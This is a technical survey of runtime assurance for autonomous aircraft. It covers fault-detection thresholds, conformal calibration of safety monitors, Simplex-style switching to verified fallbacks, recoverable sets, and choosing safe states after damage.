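Because departures are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If one departure occurs every 1,000 hours, 18 false alarms an hour amounts to 18,000 false alarms for each departure.

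Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can delay the detection of small faults. For a Gaussian residual, a false-alarm probability of 5.6 in a billion per sample requires a threshold of 5.8 standard deviations in either direction. In the aileron example, losing half the effectiveness at a deflection of 0.1 radians shifts the residual by only 2σ, so a sample would cross that threshold only about once every five minutes. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) addresses the same problem for 100,000 sensor channels. Allowing one false alert every ten days requires a threshold of about 6.8σ, which can make slow faults hard to detect, so the paper recommends accumulating evidence over time.

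The false-alarm rate at a threshold this high also depends on the extreme tail of the noise distribution, which engineers rarely know. If the noise followed the Laplace distribution that fitted Hansen and Blanke's residuals, with the same standard deviation, a threshold of 5.8σ would give about 47 false alarms an hour instead of one per 1,000 hours.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises the alarm only after the score stays above a lower threshold for several samples. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the usual approximation, in which requiring K consecutive crossings cuts the false-alarm probability from α to about α^K if the samples are roughly independent, and adds at least K − 1 samples of delay. With K = 4, a per-sample α of 0.86 per cent gives a false-alarm probability of about 5.6 in a billion,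 so the threshold drops from 5.8σ to 2.6σ.

Requiring four consecutive samples over the threshold adds a delay of at least three samples, or 0.06 seconds. The delay can be much longer, because the fault has to push the residual over the threshold in all four. Each rule below would give one false alarm per 1,000 hours at 50 Hz if the noise were Gaussian and independent. The two delays are for ailerons at half effectiveness, deflected by 0.1 and 0.2 radians.

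| Rule | Setting | Average delay, 2σ shift | Average delay, 4σ shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 5.8σ | 5 minutes | 0.6 s |
| Four in a row | 2.6σ | 5 s | 0.1 s |
| Ten in a row | 1.4σ | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| Pair of cumulative sums, k = 1 | h = 9 | 0.2 s | 0.07 s |

The cumulative sum is fastest because a large residual in one sample can make up for a small one in the next, whereas a persistence rule starts again whenever a sample falls below the threshold. Raising h from the earlier setting of 5 to 9 adds only about 0.1 seconds of delay. The advantage of a persistence rule is that one corrupted reading of 20σ, which would set off a cumulative sum immediately, cannot trigger a rule that needs four consecutive samples above the threshold.

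The α^K approximation is unreliable when noise is correlated. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.9, a crossing has roughly an even chance of being followed by another. The chance of four in a row is then about 0.0086 × 0.5³, or 0.0011, which is 200,000 times the target. Four samples at 50 Hz last only 0.08 seconds, less than most gusts. The required duration has to be longer than ordinary disturbances, and engineers have to measure the resulting false-alarm rate on recorded flights.

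Khushivant tried two ways of accumulating evidence. The first declared a fault if more than half of a flight's windows looked faulty. It caught all 12 damaged flights and misjudged one of the six healthy ones, but it needed data from the whole flight. The second, a cumulative sum, caught the damaged flights after about 21 seconds on average, but it also eventually raised an alarm on every healthy flight. Khushivant attributes these false alarms to the lack of a reset. Another likely cause is that each test flight differed slightly from the flights used to fit the healthy model, which has the same effect as a constant model error.

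### Conformal calibration from 50 unsafe runs

These settings all limit false alarms, but Feldman and colleagues set the threshold of their flight-test monitor to limit missed failures. The monitor is meant to signal when a test pilot should abort a manoeuvre on an aircraft whose stability and control coefficients are uncertain.

The first step was to simulate the sideways motion of an aircraft (sideslip, roll and yaw), with its coefficients drawn at random from a known range. In each run the pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run counted as unsafe if the lateral acceleration reached 0.5 g. The simulations continued until there were 50 unsafe runs, and the readings from each were kept up to 0.25 seconds before the acceleration reached that limit.

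During a flight, the monitor takes the three latest sets of readings, 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear formula to predict the readings 0.25 seconds ahead. It then compares that prediction y with predictions made in the same way from the simulated runs:

s = (squared distance from y to the nearest unsafe example) − (squared distance from y to the nearest safe example)

A low s means the aircraft appears to be heading for a state like those that preceded a failure, so the monitor raises an alarm when s is at or below a threshold.

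To set this threshold, Feldman and colleagues scored each of the N unsafe examples against the others and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the k-th score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With N = 50 and ε = 10 per cent, k is 46. With ε = 2 per cent, k is 50, which corresponds to the highest score. With ε = 1 per cent, k would be 51, but there are only 50 scores. The smallest miss rate the method can guarantee is therefore 1/(N + 1), or about 2 per cent for 50 examples. Guaranteeing 0.1 per cent would take 999 unsafe examples, which is practical in simulation but not in real flight.

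The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. If a new unsafe flight comes from the same source as the other 50, each of the 51 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one does is 1 in 51, whatever the shape of the distribution.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for nearest-neighbour scores. It also shows that the guarantee covers a whole flight, because checking the score at every step can only add alarms. Some of the added alarms will be false, and the guarantee does not limit false alarms. Adding a persistence rule afterwards would void the guarantee, because the rule suppresses single threshold crossings, which the guarantee counts. A designer who wants both has to build persistence into the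 score before calibrating the threshold.

The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over all the sets of 50 examples the simulator might have produced, and some sets give a worse threshold than others. In the simplest version of conformal calibration, a monitor set for a 2 per cent miss rate has about a 1 in 13 chance of a true miss rate above 5 per cent.

Feldman and colleagues built their monitor ten times, each time from a new set of 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 further runs. The average miss rate stayed within the permitted value. They also compared how often the monitor and four alternatives stayed silent on safe runs. The monitor beat an alternative that skipped the prediction, one that replaced it with a general-purpose data compression, and one that used only the current lateral acceleration. It did not beat a simple check of the predicted lateral acceleration, which is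 the better choice for a limit as well defined as 0.5 g. The nearest-neighbour score would be more useful for failures that nobody can express as a limit on one variable, but the test included none. The test covered one manoeuvre on a linear model, with no real flights.

### Faults outside the simulated distribution

Random coefficients can represent an aircraft whose rudder is weaker than expected, but not one whose rudder jams halfway through the manoeuvre or whose wing stalls. An aircraft with a jammed rudder or stalled wing may reach its limit through states unlike any of the 50 examples. Its flight is then no longer exchangeable with them, so the 1 in 51 figure no longer applies.

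Feldman and colleagues measured this effect earlier on a simulated quadcopter flying among pillars, with 25 recorded crashes and a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent. When the recordings included crashes into both upper and lower pillars, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent, even when the test flights hit them in different proportions. When the recordings left out crashes into the upper pillars, the miss rate rose steadily as those crashes became more common in the test flights.

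They also give a ceiling on the miss rate:

ε + N/(N + 1) · (2d − d²)

Here d is the total variation distance between simulated and real failures, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose one real failure in ten is of a kind the simulator never produced, so d is 0.1. With 50 examples, the guaranteed ceiling on the miss rate rises from 2 per cent to about 21 per cent. If the monitor misses all the unfamiliar failures, its actual miss rate is about 12 per cent. Nobody knows d for faults nobody has thought of, so the formula is better for showing how quickly the guarantee weakens as d grows than for certifying a monitor.

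Changing the controller also changes how it fails. When Feldman and colleagues made the quadcopter's controller avoid the region the monitor had classified as unsafe, collisions fell only from 52 to 32 per cent of flights, because new crashes occurred outside that region, at the pillars' corners. Engineers should therefore collect new failures and recalibrate the monitor after retraining a learned controller.

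### The time budget

Detection is only the first part of the delay. Suppose that a monitor takes 0.1 seconds to detect a change and 0.3 seconds to confirm it, and that the switch to the fallback takes another 0.2 seconds. The learned controller stays in charge for 0.6 seconds after the departure begins. A divergence that doubles every 0.5 seconds grows in that time by

2^(0.6/0.5) ≈ 2.3

A bank-angle error of 10 degrees grows to 23 degrees in the 0.6 seconds the process takes. If the fallback can recover from an error of up to 40 degrees (a crude stand-in for its recoverable set), the process has to start before the error passes 17 degrees. Without the confirmation step, the error grows by a factor of only 1.5, and the process can start as late as 26 degrees. Confirmation therefore has to prevent enough false alarms to justify losing nine degrees of margin. If the error instead doubles every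 0.2 seconds, it grows eightfold in 0.6 seconds, and the process has to start before the error passes 5 degrees, which ordinary turbulence might exceed.

A jammed control surface can use up the margin even without instability. If the example aircraft's ailerons jam at 20 degrees during level flight and nothing opposes the roll, after 0.6 seconds the aircraft has banked 25 degrees and is rolling at 70 degrees per second. It will pass 40 degrees of bank about 0.2 seconds later, so the fallback has to handle the roll rate as well as the bank angle.

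The 0.25-second warning from Feldman and colleagues' monitor would be too short for this budget, because confirmation and switching alone take 0.5 seconds. The warning is also about as long as a person takes just to react to a visual signal. A longer prediction would give more warning but be less accurate, because the uncertain coefficients would have more time to affect it. The budget should also use a slow detection time, such as the 95th percentile, because many of the faults that matter take longer than average to detect.

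An early alarm is useful only if some response still works. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms by saving the simulator's state at regular points in each attempt, then restarting from those points with different responses. They called a point recoverable if they estimated at least a 50 per cent chance of completing the task from it. In one group of 66 failures, 14 had a recoverable point if the controller carried on. Adding a scripted recovery raised the number to 34. The other 32 had no recoverable saved point with either response, so even a perfect monitor would have needed a different response to meet the 50 per cent standard.

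The same procedure would work in a flight simulator. Engineers could inject a fault, hand control to the fallback at successively later moments, and find the last moment from which the fallback usually succeeds. Detection, confirmation and switching must all finish by then. This deadline will differ between a fault in cruise and the same fault just after takeoff.

### Combining several monitors

An aircraft might carry a physical model, a learned model and a rotor-speed monitor. The simplest ways to combine them are to act when any one raises an alarm, when at least two do, or only when all three do. Suppose each monitor detects 90 per cent of faults and has a 0.1 per cent false-alarm probability per decision. The last column also assumes that a shared sensor corrupts all three at once in 1 decision in 10,000.

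| Rule | Faults detected | False alarms per million decisions, independent monitors | The same, with a shared sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 99.9% | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 3 | 103 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.001 | 100 |

When the three monitors are independent, a majority vote detects more faults than any single monitor and gives far fewer false alarms. The shared sensor removes most of that benefit because it sets a minimum of 100 false alarms per million decisions, or 18 an hour at 50 Hz. Requiring all three monitors to agree then loses a quarter of the detections while barely reducing false alarms. The detection figures also assume independence. If a blocked pitot tube makes a weakened surface look normal to every monitor that uses airspeed, all of them miss the fault.

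Requiring the networks in an ensemble to agree has the same weakness. Prashant and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only when all five of its networks flag a transition as unusual. They added this rule because a high guaranteed detection rate otherwise brings a high false-positive rate, and they found that each added network helped less. All five were trained on the same simulator, so they could all flag an ordinary gust that was missing from the training data. The detector's overall AUROC was still only 0.76 to 0.88.

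A vote also discards how strongly each monitor responded. Weighted evidence keeps this information by using likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a reading is with a fault and without one. Khushivant calculated six ratios for each window, comparing a fault model for each motor with a healthy model, and used the largest. This raised AUROC to 0.837, from 0.791 with a single fault model for all motors. Unlike a vote, which needs only thresholds, this method needs examples of faults or at least a credible simulation of them.

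If the monitors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two ratios of 10 to 1 in favour of a fault combine to give 100 to 1. If both monitors respond to the same noise in the same gyroscope, the second adds no evidence and the combined ratio is still 10 to 1. A reasonable precaution is to combine monitors that share a sensor into one score, then take a vote across the groups. Inertial sensors, air data and actuator feedback could each form a group, though a drop in supply voltage could still affect all three.

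### Needless reversions and missed departures

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the fallback does. Let p be the probability of a departure during a flight, d the share of departures in which the alarm comes in time for the fallback to prevent the loss, L the loss prevented and C the cost of a needless reversion. Acting on alarms is worthwhile if the probability f of a false alarm on a healthy flight is below

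f* = p/(1 − p) · dL/C

For example, if there is one departure per 1,000 flights, d is 0.9, and a crash costs 100 times as much as a needless reversion, f* is about 9 per cent of flights. If the fallback is a parachute that damages the aircraft, so that a crash costs only ten times as much as a needless reversion, f* falls to 0.9 per cent. Late alarms lower d, so the acceptable false alarm rate is lower for a slow monitor than for a fast one.

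Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation for robots that stop and start again after an alarm. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned for a 5 per cent rate, did worse than having no monitor. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 judgements based on standard detection and timing scores, but in 15 comparisons of overall loss, none did better than never intervening. A failure in these tests only wasted time, so a monitor could save little. A crash is much worse, which raises f*, but departures in flight should also be much rarer than the robots' failures, which lowers it.

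Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, built the trade-off into the switching rule. Their simulated six-rotor drone had to stay inside a box of airspace, and wind pushed it out on about a quarter of flights. The fallback, which was irreversible, stopped the rotors and released a parachute. Training penalized the rule by 1 for leaving the box and by α for using the parachute, so a larger α made parachute use less likely. The learned rule used distance to the boundary, velocity and wind, and for various values of α it achieved a better balance than releasing the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. The rule was designed to respond to the risk of leaving the box rather than to changed dynamics, but the same penalties could be used to set the threshold for a residual.

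When training started from random weights, the rule released the parachute on every flight, partly because even a small chance of release at each step makes release almost certain over hundreds or thousands of steps.

Designers may also make the switching rule too cautious, and a rule that reverts too readily can make the learned controller pointless. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing switching rules as overly conservative. In simulations with aircraft models, its method let the experimental controller fly for longer while keeping the aircraft safe.

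A single threshold also requires the same evidence for every response, although some responses do little harm if the alarm is false. On weak evidence, the aircraft could limit its bank angle, climb if it has room, or make a short test input. In the aileron example, moving the ailerons by 0.1 radians instead of 0.01 makes the residual ten times larger, so a real loss of effectiveness would show up within about a second and a false alarm would usually fade. The aircraft can then wait for stronger evidence before it switches to the fallback, unless the fault is developing too fast.

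## Handing control to a fallback and reaching a safe state

Once the evidence for a departure is strong enough, a switch transfers control of the aircraft from the learned controller to the fallback. The classic version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes Simplex as having an unverified advanced controller, a baseline controller that has been proved safe, and a decision module that monitors the aircraft's state and chooses between them. On an autonomous aircraft, the advanced controller is the learned one and the baseline controller is the fallback.

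F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

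The safety proof depends only on what the fallback can do, however complicated the unverified controller is. Engineers can therefore change that controller without repeating the proof, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This doesn't hold if the monitor was calibrated on the old controller's failures, as Feldman and colleagues' was.

### The recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy the limits now from states in which the vehicle can go on satisfying them. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

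Miller and colleagues define a recoverable set as a set of safe states in which every step under the fallback keeps the aircraft in the set. Once in the set, the aircraft therefore stays safe for as long as the fallback flies it. The monitor should switch to the fallback when one more step under the learned controller would take the aircraft out of the set, which can be well before the aircraft reaches any limit.

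The aircraft in the aileron example has roll acceleration ṗ = −2p + 10δ, a bank limit of 40 degrees, and ailerons that deflect by up to 20 degrees. If it is rolling at 1 radian per second (57 degrees per second) when the fallback applies full opposite aileron, the roll takes 0.23 seconds to stop and adds 6 degrees of bank, even if the ailerons move instantly. If the monitor triggers the fallback only at the 40-degree limit, the bank reaches 46 degrees. To stay within the limit at this roll rate, the fallback has to take over by 34 degrees.

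Simulating the learned controller a few seconds ahead, and switching if it is about to break a limit, does not guarantee safety. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which one step of the unverified controller takes the system to a state that is still safe, but from which both controllers lead to a crash. A one-step lookahead allows that step. A longer lookahead would catch it, but a similar counterexample can be built with a longer path to the crash, so no fixed lookahead is long enough for every system. In simulations of vehicles following a leader, they readily found cases in which vehicles using this type of lookahead rule broke the safety limits.

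A sound check simulates the fallback taking over after the unverified learned controller's next command, as Mehmood and colleagues do at every step. Their software proposes a sequence that starts with that command and continues with a backup manoeuvre. The decision module accepts the sequence only if all of it is safe and it ends in a condition the aircraft can maintain. If the check fails or takes too long, the aircraft flies the last sequence that passed. The backup controller does not need to be verified in advance, because the decision module checks each of its plans. In simulation, 15 F-16s under neural-network control crossed a circle at the same time and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

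The monitor also has to allow for the time between its own checks. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to derive such allowances. In one of their examples, a drone moves sideways to avoid an intruder flying straight at it, and the fallback has to take over before the gap closes to

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

Here D is the required separation, V the top speed of each aircraft, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D. With D = 50 metres, V = 20 metres per second and A = 4 metres per second squared, the gap is 254 metres if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and 290 metres if it checks once a second.

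Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can be unnecessary, because the unverified controller might have left the set briefly and come back without harm. Miller and colleagues trained their switching rule to permit such excursions. But there is little reason to expect a controller that has left its trained envelope to come back by itself.

### Filtering commands instead of switching

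A switch takes all control away from the learned controller at once. A filter changes its command only as much as safety requires, and usually relies on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter permits only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Let h be height above a floor and α be 0.1 per second. The filter then allows a descent at 10 metres per second from 100 metres above the floor, but only 1 metre per second from 10 metres above it. Most such filters solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the one requested.

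Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, replaced the optimisation with a weighted average, which needs less computation:

u = (1 − λ)u₁ + λu₂, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here u₁ is the command from the pilot or learned controller, u₂ is the command from a backup manoeuvre, and β is a positive constant. The software finds h by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state and taking the smallest safety margin along the way. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, so the requested command passes almost unchanged, and it rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set, where the backup has full control. For example, if h is in metres and β is 0.01, the backup has 5 per cent of the control when the margin is 300 metres and about half when it is 70.

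The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flew this filter, called Guardrails, in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The limits were a load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a virtual fence. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside the fence and the altitude limits, but it exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because it responded to commands in a more complicated way than the simple lag in the model. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control moved back and forth between pilot and backup. Some tests also ended in a rapid loss of speed, which the filter did not control.

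The flights are good evidence that a filter can work with a very simple model, since Guardrails treated the F-16 as a point mass with zero angle of attack and no wind. But every test used a healthy aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues note that the safety guarantee depends on the model.

A full switch has a further advantage when the aircraft's dynamics have changed. The Guardrails filter barely alters the learned controller's commands when the aircraft is far from a limit, which is reasonable if the controller flies well but is heading for the wrong place. If a jammed aileron has made the controller's commands unsuitable everywhere, the filter will let it fly badly until the aircraft nears the edge of the recoverable set, and the remaining margin may then be too small. A filter is therefore better for enforcing altitude limits and fences, and a switch is better for responding to an alarm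 about the aircraft itself, but an aircraft can carry both.

### What ASTM and NASA require

The main industry standard for this architecture is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as active. NASA's *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives preliminary recommendations meant to inform regulators.

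| Subject | ASTM | Brat and Pai |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Detects behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state; selects exactly one source of commands | Works in all foreseeable conditions; is as independent of the monitored system as possible |
| Fallback | Has a command ready when the monitor selects it; uses only checked data; stays within set bounds | Is safe from any viable state in which the monitor may call on it |
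| Switching | Causes no adverse transients; avoids frequent switching back and forth | Does not introduce instability |
| Timing | The designer quantifies every delay from sensor input to completed recovery | The monitor detects a coming violation early enough for the fallback to prevent it |
| Learned controller | May lack conventional certification evidence, but the architecture must not excuse poor design | Keeps its usual assurance obligations |

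The monitor, switch and fallback must also meet the assurance level normally required for the learned controller's job. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 edition of the standard, give the example of a function that needs the highest level, A, in which case the parts that bound it also need level A.

Two of the requirements are hard to meet when the aircraft has changed. ASTM defines coverage as the set of operating points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe, with evidence for both gathered before the flight. Designers must ensure that the aircraft operates only within this coverage. If they describe it only by speed and altitude, an aircraft with a jammed aileron appears to be inside it, although nobody has shown that the fallback works with that fault. The coverage has to include the vehicle's properties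 (θ in x′ = f(x, u, θ)) as well as its state (x).

The other difficult requirement is independence. Brat and Pai recommend that a failure that disables the main function not also disable the backup. A fallback on a separate computer can meet this requirement for a software error, but a jammed aileron is harder to handle because both controllers use the same ailerons. For such a failure, the designer needs either a fallback that works without the failed actuator or a safe state that needs no actuators, such as a descent by parachute.

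### Recoverable sets for a damaged aircraft

The 34-degree switching point in the aileron example is correct only for the healthy aircraft. The table repeats the calculation for two faults, again with a roll rate of 57 degrees per second, a bank limit of 40 degrees and ailerons that move instantly. In the last row, one aileron has jammed at half its travel in the direction that adds to the roll.

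| Condition | Acceleration against the roll (rad/s²) | Time to stop the roll (s) | Added bank | Latest bank angle for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.5 | 0.23 | 6° | 34° |
| Half the effectiveness lost | 1.75 | 0.38 | 10° | 30° |
| One aileron jammed | 0.87 | 0.59 | 14° | 26° |

If the monitor still switches at 34 degrees after the jam, the aircraft reaches about 48 degrees. In Slagel and colleagues' sidestep, a monitor set for the healthy drone also switches about two seconds late if damage halves the drone's sideways acceleration, because the required gap grows from 254 to 337 metres.

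Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from it. Online checking doesn't remove this problem. In Mehmood and colleagues' design, the stored backup sequence has passed a simulation of the undamaged aircraft. If an aileron then jams, that sequence may fail, and so may every new one until the model is updated.

One solution is to use the smallest recoverable set over a list of possible faults. In the example, the monitor would always switch at 26 degrees. This requires no diagnosis, so it works from the first moment of a fault on the list. But it prevents the healthy aircraft from using bank angles above 26 degrees at that roll rate, and the restriction grows with every fault on the list. If the list includes both ailerons jamming at half travel in the same direction, the ailerons can't stop the roll from any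 state. The recoverable set then depends on whether the rudder can stop the roll.

### Re-estimating the envelope in flight

A less restrictive solution is to work out the new limits after the fault. ASTM lets designers define limits that change in flight, although these may be imprecise and need an extra safety margin.

The software first estimates the aircraft's new coefficients, for example by recursive least squares. It then finds the steady conditions that the aircraft can hold with its remaining control, such as level flight or a gentle turn at a given speed. Next it calculates the states from which the fallback can reach one of those conditions without exceeding a limit. Finally it shrinks this set to allow for uncertainty in the estimates, and passes the result to the monitor and the fallback.

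The set shrinks less when the data include larger aileron deflections. When the ailerons lose half their effectiveness, one second of data with typical deflections of 0.05 radians gives a coefficient estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. A cautious designer might subtract two standard deviations and use 3.6, which moves the latest switching angle from 30 degrees to about 28. With deflections of only 0.01 radians, the standard deviation is 3.5, and subtracting twice that gives a negative number. With that much uncertainty, the ailerons might have no effect, so the software can't identify any rolling state from which they are sure to recover the aircraft.

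The estimates also describe only the conditions in which the aircraft has flown since the fault. At 15 metres per second, a control surface produces only about half the force it produces at 21, so an aircraft that turns well enough in cruise may not be able to hold its wings level during a slow landing. The stall is even harder to predict, because data from cruise show how quickly lift rises with angle of attack, but not the angle at which it stops rising. Ice or a damaged leading edge can lower that angle. It is safest to assume that the envelope extends only a little beyond the speeds and angles the aircraft has already flown with the fault.

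Computing time used to be the main obstacle, since an exact recoverable set for a full aircraft model takes far too long to calculate in flight. *Safe Maneuvering Envelope Estimation Based on a Physical Approach* (Lombaerts et al., 2013) reduced the computing time by treating the aircraft's fast and slow motions separately, and included the uncertainty in the aerodynamic coefficients. Later NASA work displayed such limits to airline pilots in a flight simulator. Guardrails simulates one backup manoeuvre from the current state instead of calculating the whole set, so a new estimate of the roll response would take effect at the next control step.

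The evidence is strongest for the first step, because Strack van Schijndel and colleagues' rotor estimates and the Virginia Tech aileron estimates both came from flight data. An autonomous aircraft would also have to do the remaining steps within seconds of a real fault, without a pilot to judge whether the new limits look sensible. This is much harder than displaying the limits in a simulator.

### Choosing a safe state

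The fallback must take the aircraft to a safe state. The table lists the usual choices, ordered by how much of the mission the aircraft abandons in each.

| Safe state | What a fixed-wing aircraft needs | What a multirotor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flight within tighter limits | Enough control about every axis to correct for gusts | Enough spare thrust to correct for gusts |
| Steady flight | Airspeed above the stall, and enough roll control to hold a gentle turn | Thrust equal to weight, with control of roll and pitch |
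| Return to base | The same, plus reliable turns in at least one direction and enough energy | The same, plus control of position and enough energy |
| Immediate landing | Precise control of speed and descent, and a long clear strip | Control of descent and a small clear area |
| Parachute | Enough height, and a speed within the parachute's limits | Enough height, and stopped rotors |
| Controlled termination | Almost no control, but empty ground below | Almost no control, but empty ground below |

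An option lower on the list can require more control than one above it. Landing a fixed-wing aircraft takes more control than circling, so an aircraft that can hold a steady turn may be unable to land. Pilots of damaged aircraft often slow to landing speed while still high to find out how the aircraft handles. A fallback could do the same, and return to the faster speed if the control surfaces approach their limits.

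Tighter limits, such as a lower maximum bank angle, are easy to apply and often the right first response. In a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, the wing has to carry 1.41 times the aircraft's weight, which raises the stall speed by 19 per cent. At 20 degrees, the increase is only 3 per cent, but the turn needs more space. At 21 metres per second, the turn radius is about 45 metres at 45 degrees of bank and 124 metres at 20 degrees. A return route can also take account of the fault. If a jammed aileron leaves plenty of roll control to the left and little to the right, the fallback can plan a route with only left turns.

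Fixed-wing aircraft and multirotors fail differently. A well-balanced fixed-wing aircraft tends to keep flying for a while without any commands, and it can glide if its engine stops. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 10, it covers 3 kilometres from a height of 300 metres. But it can't stop in the air while the fault is diagnosed. A multirotor can hover, and hovering is a good safe state as long as the rotors work. An earlier quadrotor version of Guardrails used stopping as its backup manoeuvre, and it halted the aircraft from over 100 kilometres per hour before a virtual fence. If its rotors stop at a height of 100 metres, however, a multirotor hits the ground in about 4.5 seconds.

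A multirotor's rotors provide both lift and control. If a quadrotor loses a rotor completely, the opposite rotor has to slow almost to a stop to keep the aircraft level, and the other two carry the weight. Both turn in the same direction, so the aircraft spins. It can still control where it goes by tilting its spin axis, but each working rotor has to produce twice its normal thrust. A heavily loaded quadrotor whose rotors normally hover at 75 per cent of maximum speed would have to run these two at 106 per cent, so its only choices are a rapid descent or a parachute.

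If one rotor fails, a six-rotor aircraft can switch off the opposite rotor and fly on the other four, each at one and a half times its normal thrust. If neighbouring rotors turn in opposite directions, as is usual, those four can't control yaw independently of roll and pitch, so the fallback may have to let the aircraft's heading drift.

Irreversible options limit how long the fallback can try the others. If a parachute needs 50 metres to open and the aircraft is sinking at 10 metres per second from 120 metres, the fallback has seven seconds to try something else. Controlled termination does not need that height, but its safety depends on what is on the ground below. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design study for a low-flying cargo drone, ALAADy, in which crossing a virtual fence ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. Just after takeoff, an aircraft may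 be too low for a parachute and too slow to turn back, so coming down in a clear area beyond the runway may be its only safe option.

ASTM requires a priority scheme when several fallbacks are available, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. It also requires the monitor to be able to switch between fallbacks. A switch may be needed if the first choice was based on a wrong diagnosis or if one fault causes another.

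### Switching transients and the return of control

Switching to the fallback can itself upset the aircraft. Suppose one aileron has jammed at 0.1 radians and the learned controller is holding the other at −0.1 to keep the wings level. The fallback has no record of this correction and starts by commanding both ailerons to centre. The aircraft immediately starts to roll, accelerating at 0.5 rad/s² (29 degrees per second squared), and would settle at a roll rate of 14 degrees per second if no control input opposed it.

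The usual remedy is to start the fallback from the last command and let it move gradually to its own. This is sensible if the learned controller was still holding the aircraft steady, but if it had just needlessly commanded full aileron, copying that command would prolong the problem. A compromise is to start from the average command over the last second or so of steady flight. The fallback should also run in the background throughout the flight so that its command is ready, but its error-correcting terms have to follow the commands the aircraft actually receives. Otherwise they will keep growing in response to motion that the fallback doesn't control.

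Fading from one controller to the other over half a second also makes the switch smoother. But it takes time, and a mixture of two sensible commands can be worse than either. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight at it.

Control can return to the learned controller quickly if the alarm concerned only the aircraft's position or attitude. Mehmood and colleagues return it as soon as a new command passes the safety check. In Slagel and colleagues' sidestep, the fallback keeps control until the intruder has passed and is more than the required distance behind. A stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

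An alarm about changed dynamics calls for more caution, because the fallback may have restored normal speed and attitude while a fault such as a jammed aileron still keeps the aircraft outside the learned controller's trained envelope. A small residual is weak evidence of recovery, since a fallback that flies gently barely moves the controls, so a remaining fault may not show. The monitor should therefore return control only after the aircraft has responded normally to a deliberate test input, and preferably only after an identified cause, such as a gust or ice that has melted, has clearly gone. Unless both conditions are met, the simplest rule is to leave the fallback in control until the aircraft lands.

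### Adapting instead of reverting

A damaged aircraft may fly better with a controller that adapts to the damage than with a simple fallback designed for the healthy aircraft, and it may need good control for a long time if it is far from a landing site. DARPA's LINC programme is based on learning the vehicle's new behaviour and continuing to operate.

NASA tested an adaptive neural network that adjusted the flight controls of a modified F-15 during flight. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which software simulated a frozen stabilator, one of the two movable halves of the horizontal tail. Both halves normally move together to pitch the aircraft, so when one is frozen, every pitch command also causes a roll. Pilots flew in formation with and without the network so that engineers could compare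 the handling.

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections get out of phase with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. The software that steers an autonomous aircraft along its route makes similar corrections and can cause the same kind of oscillation.

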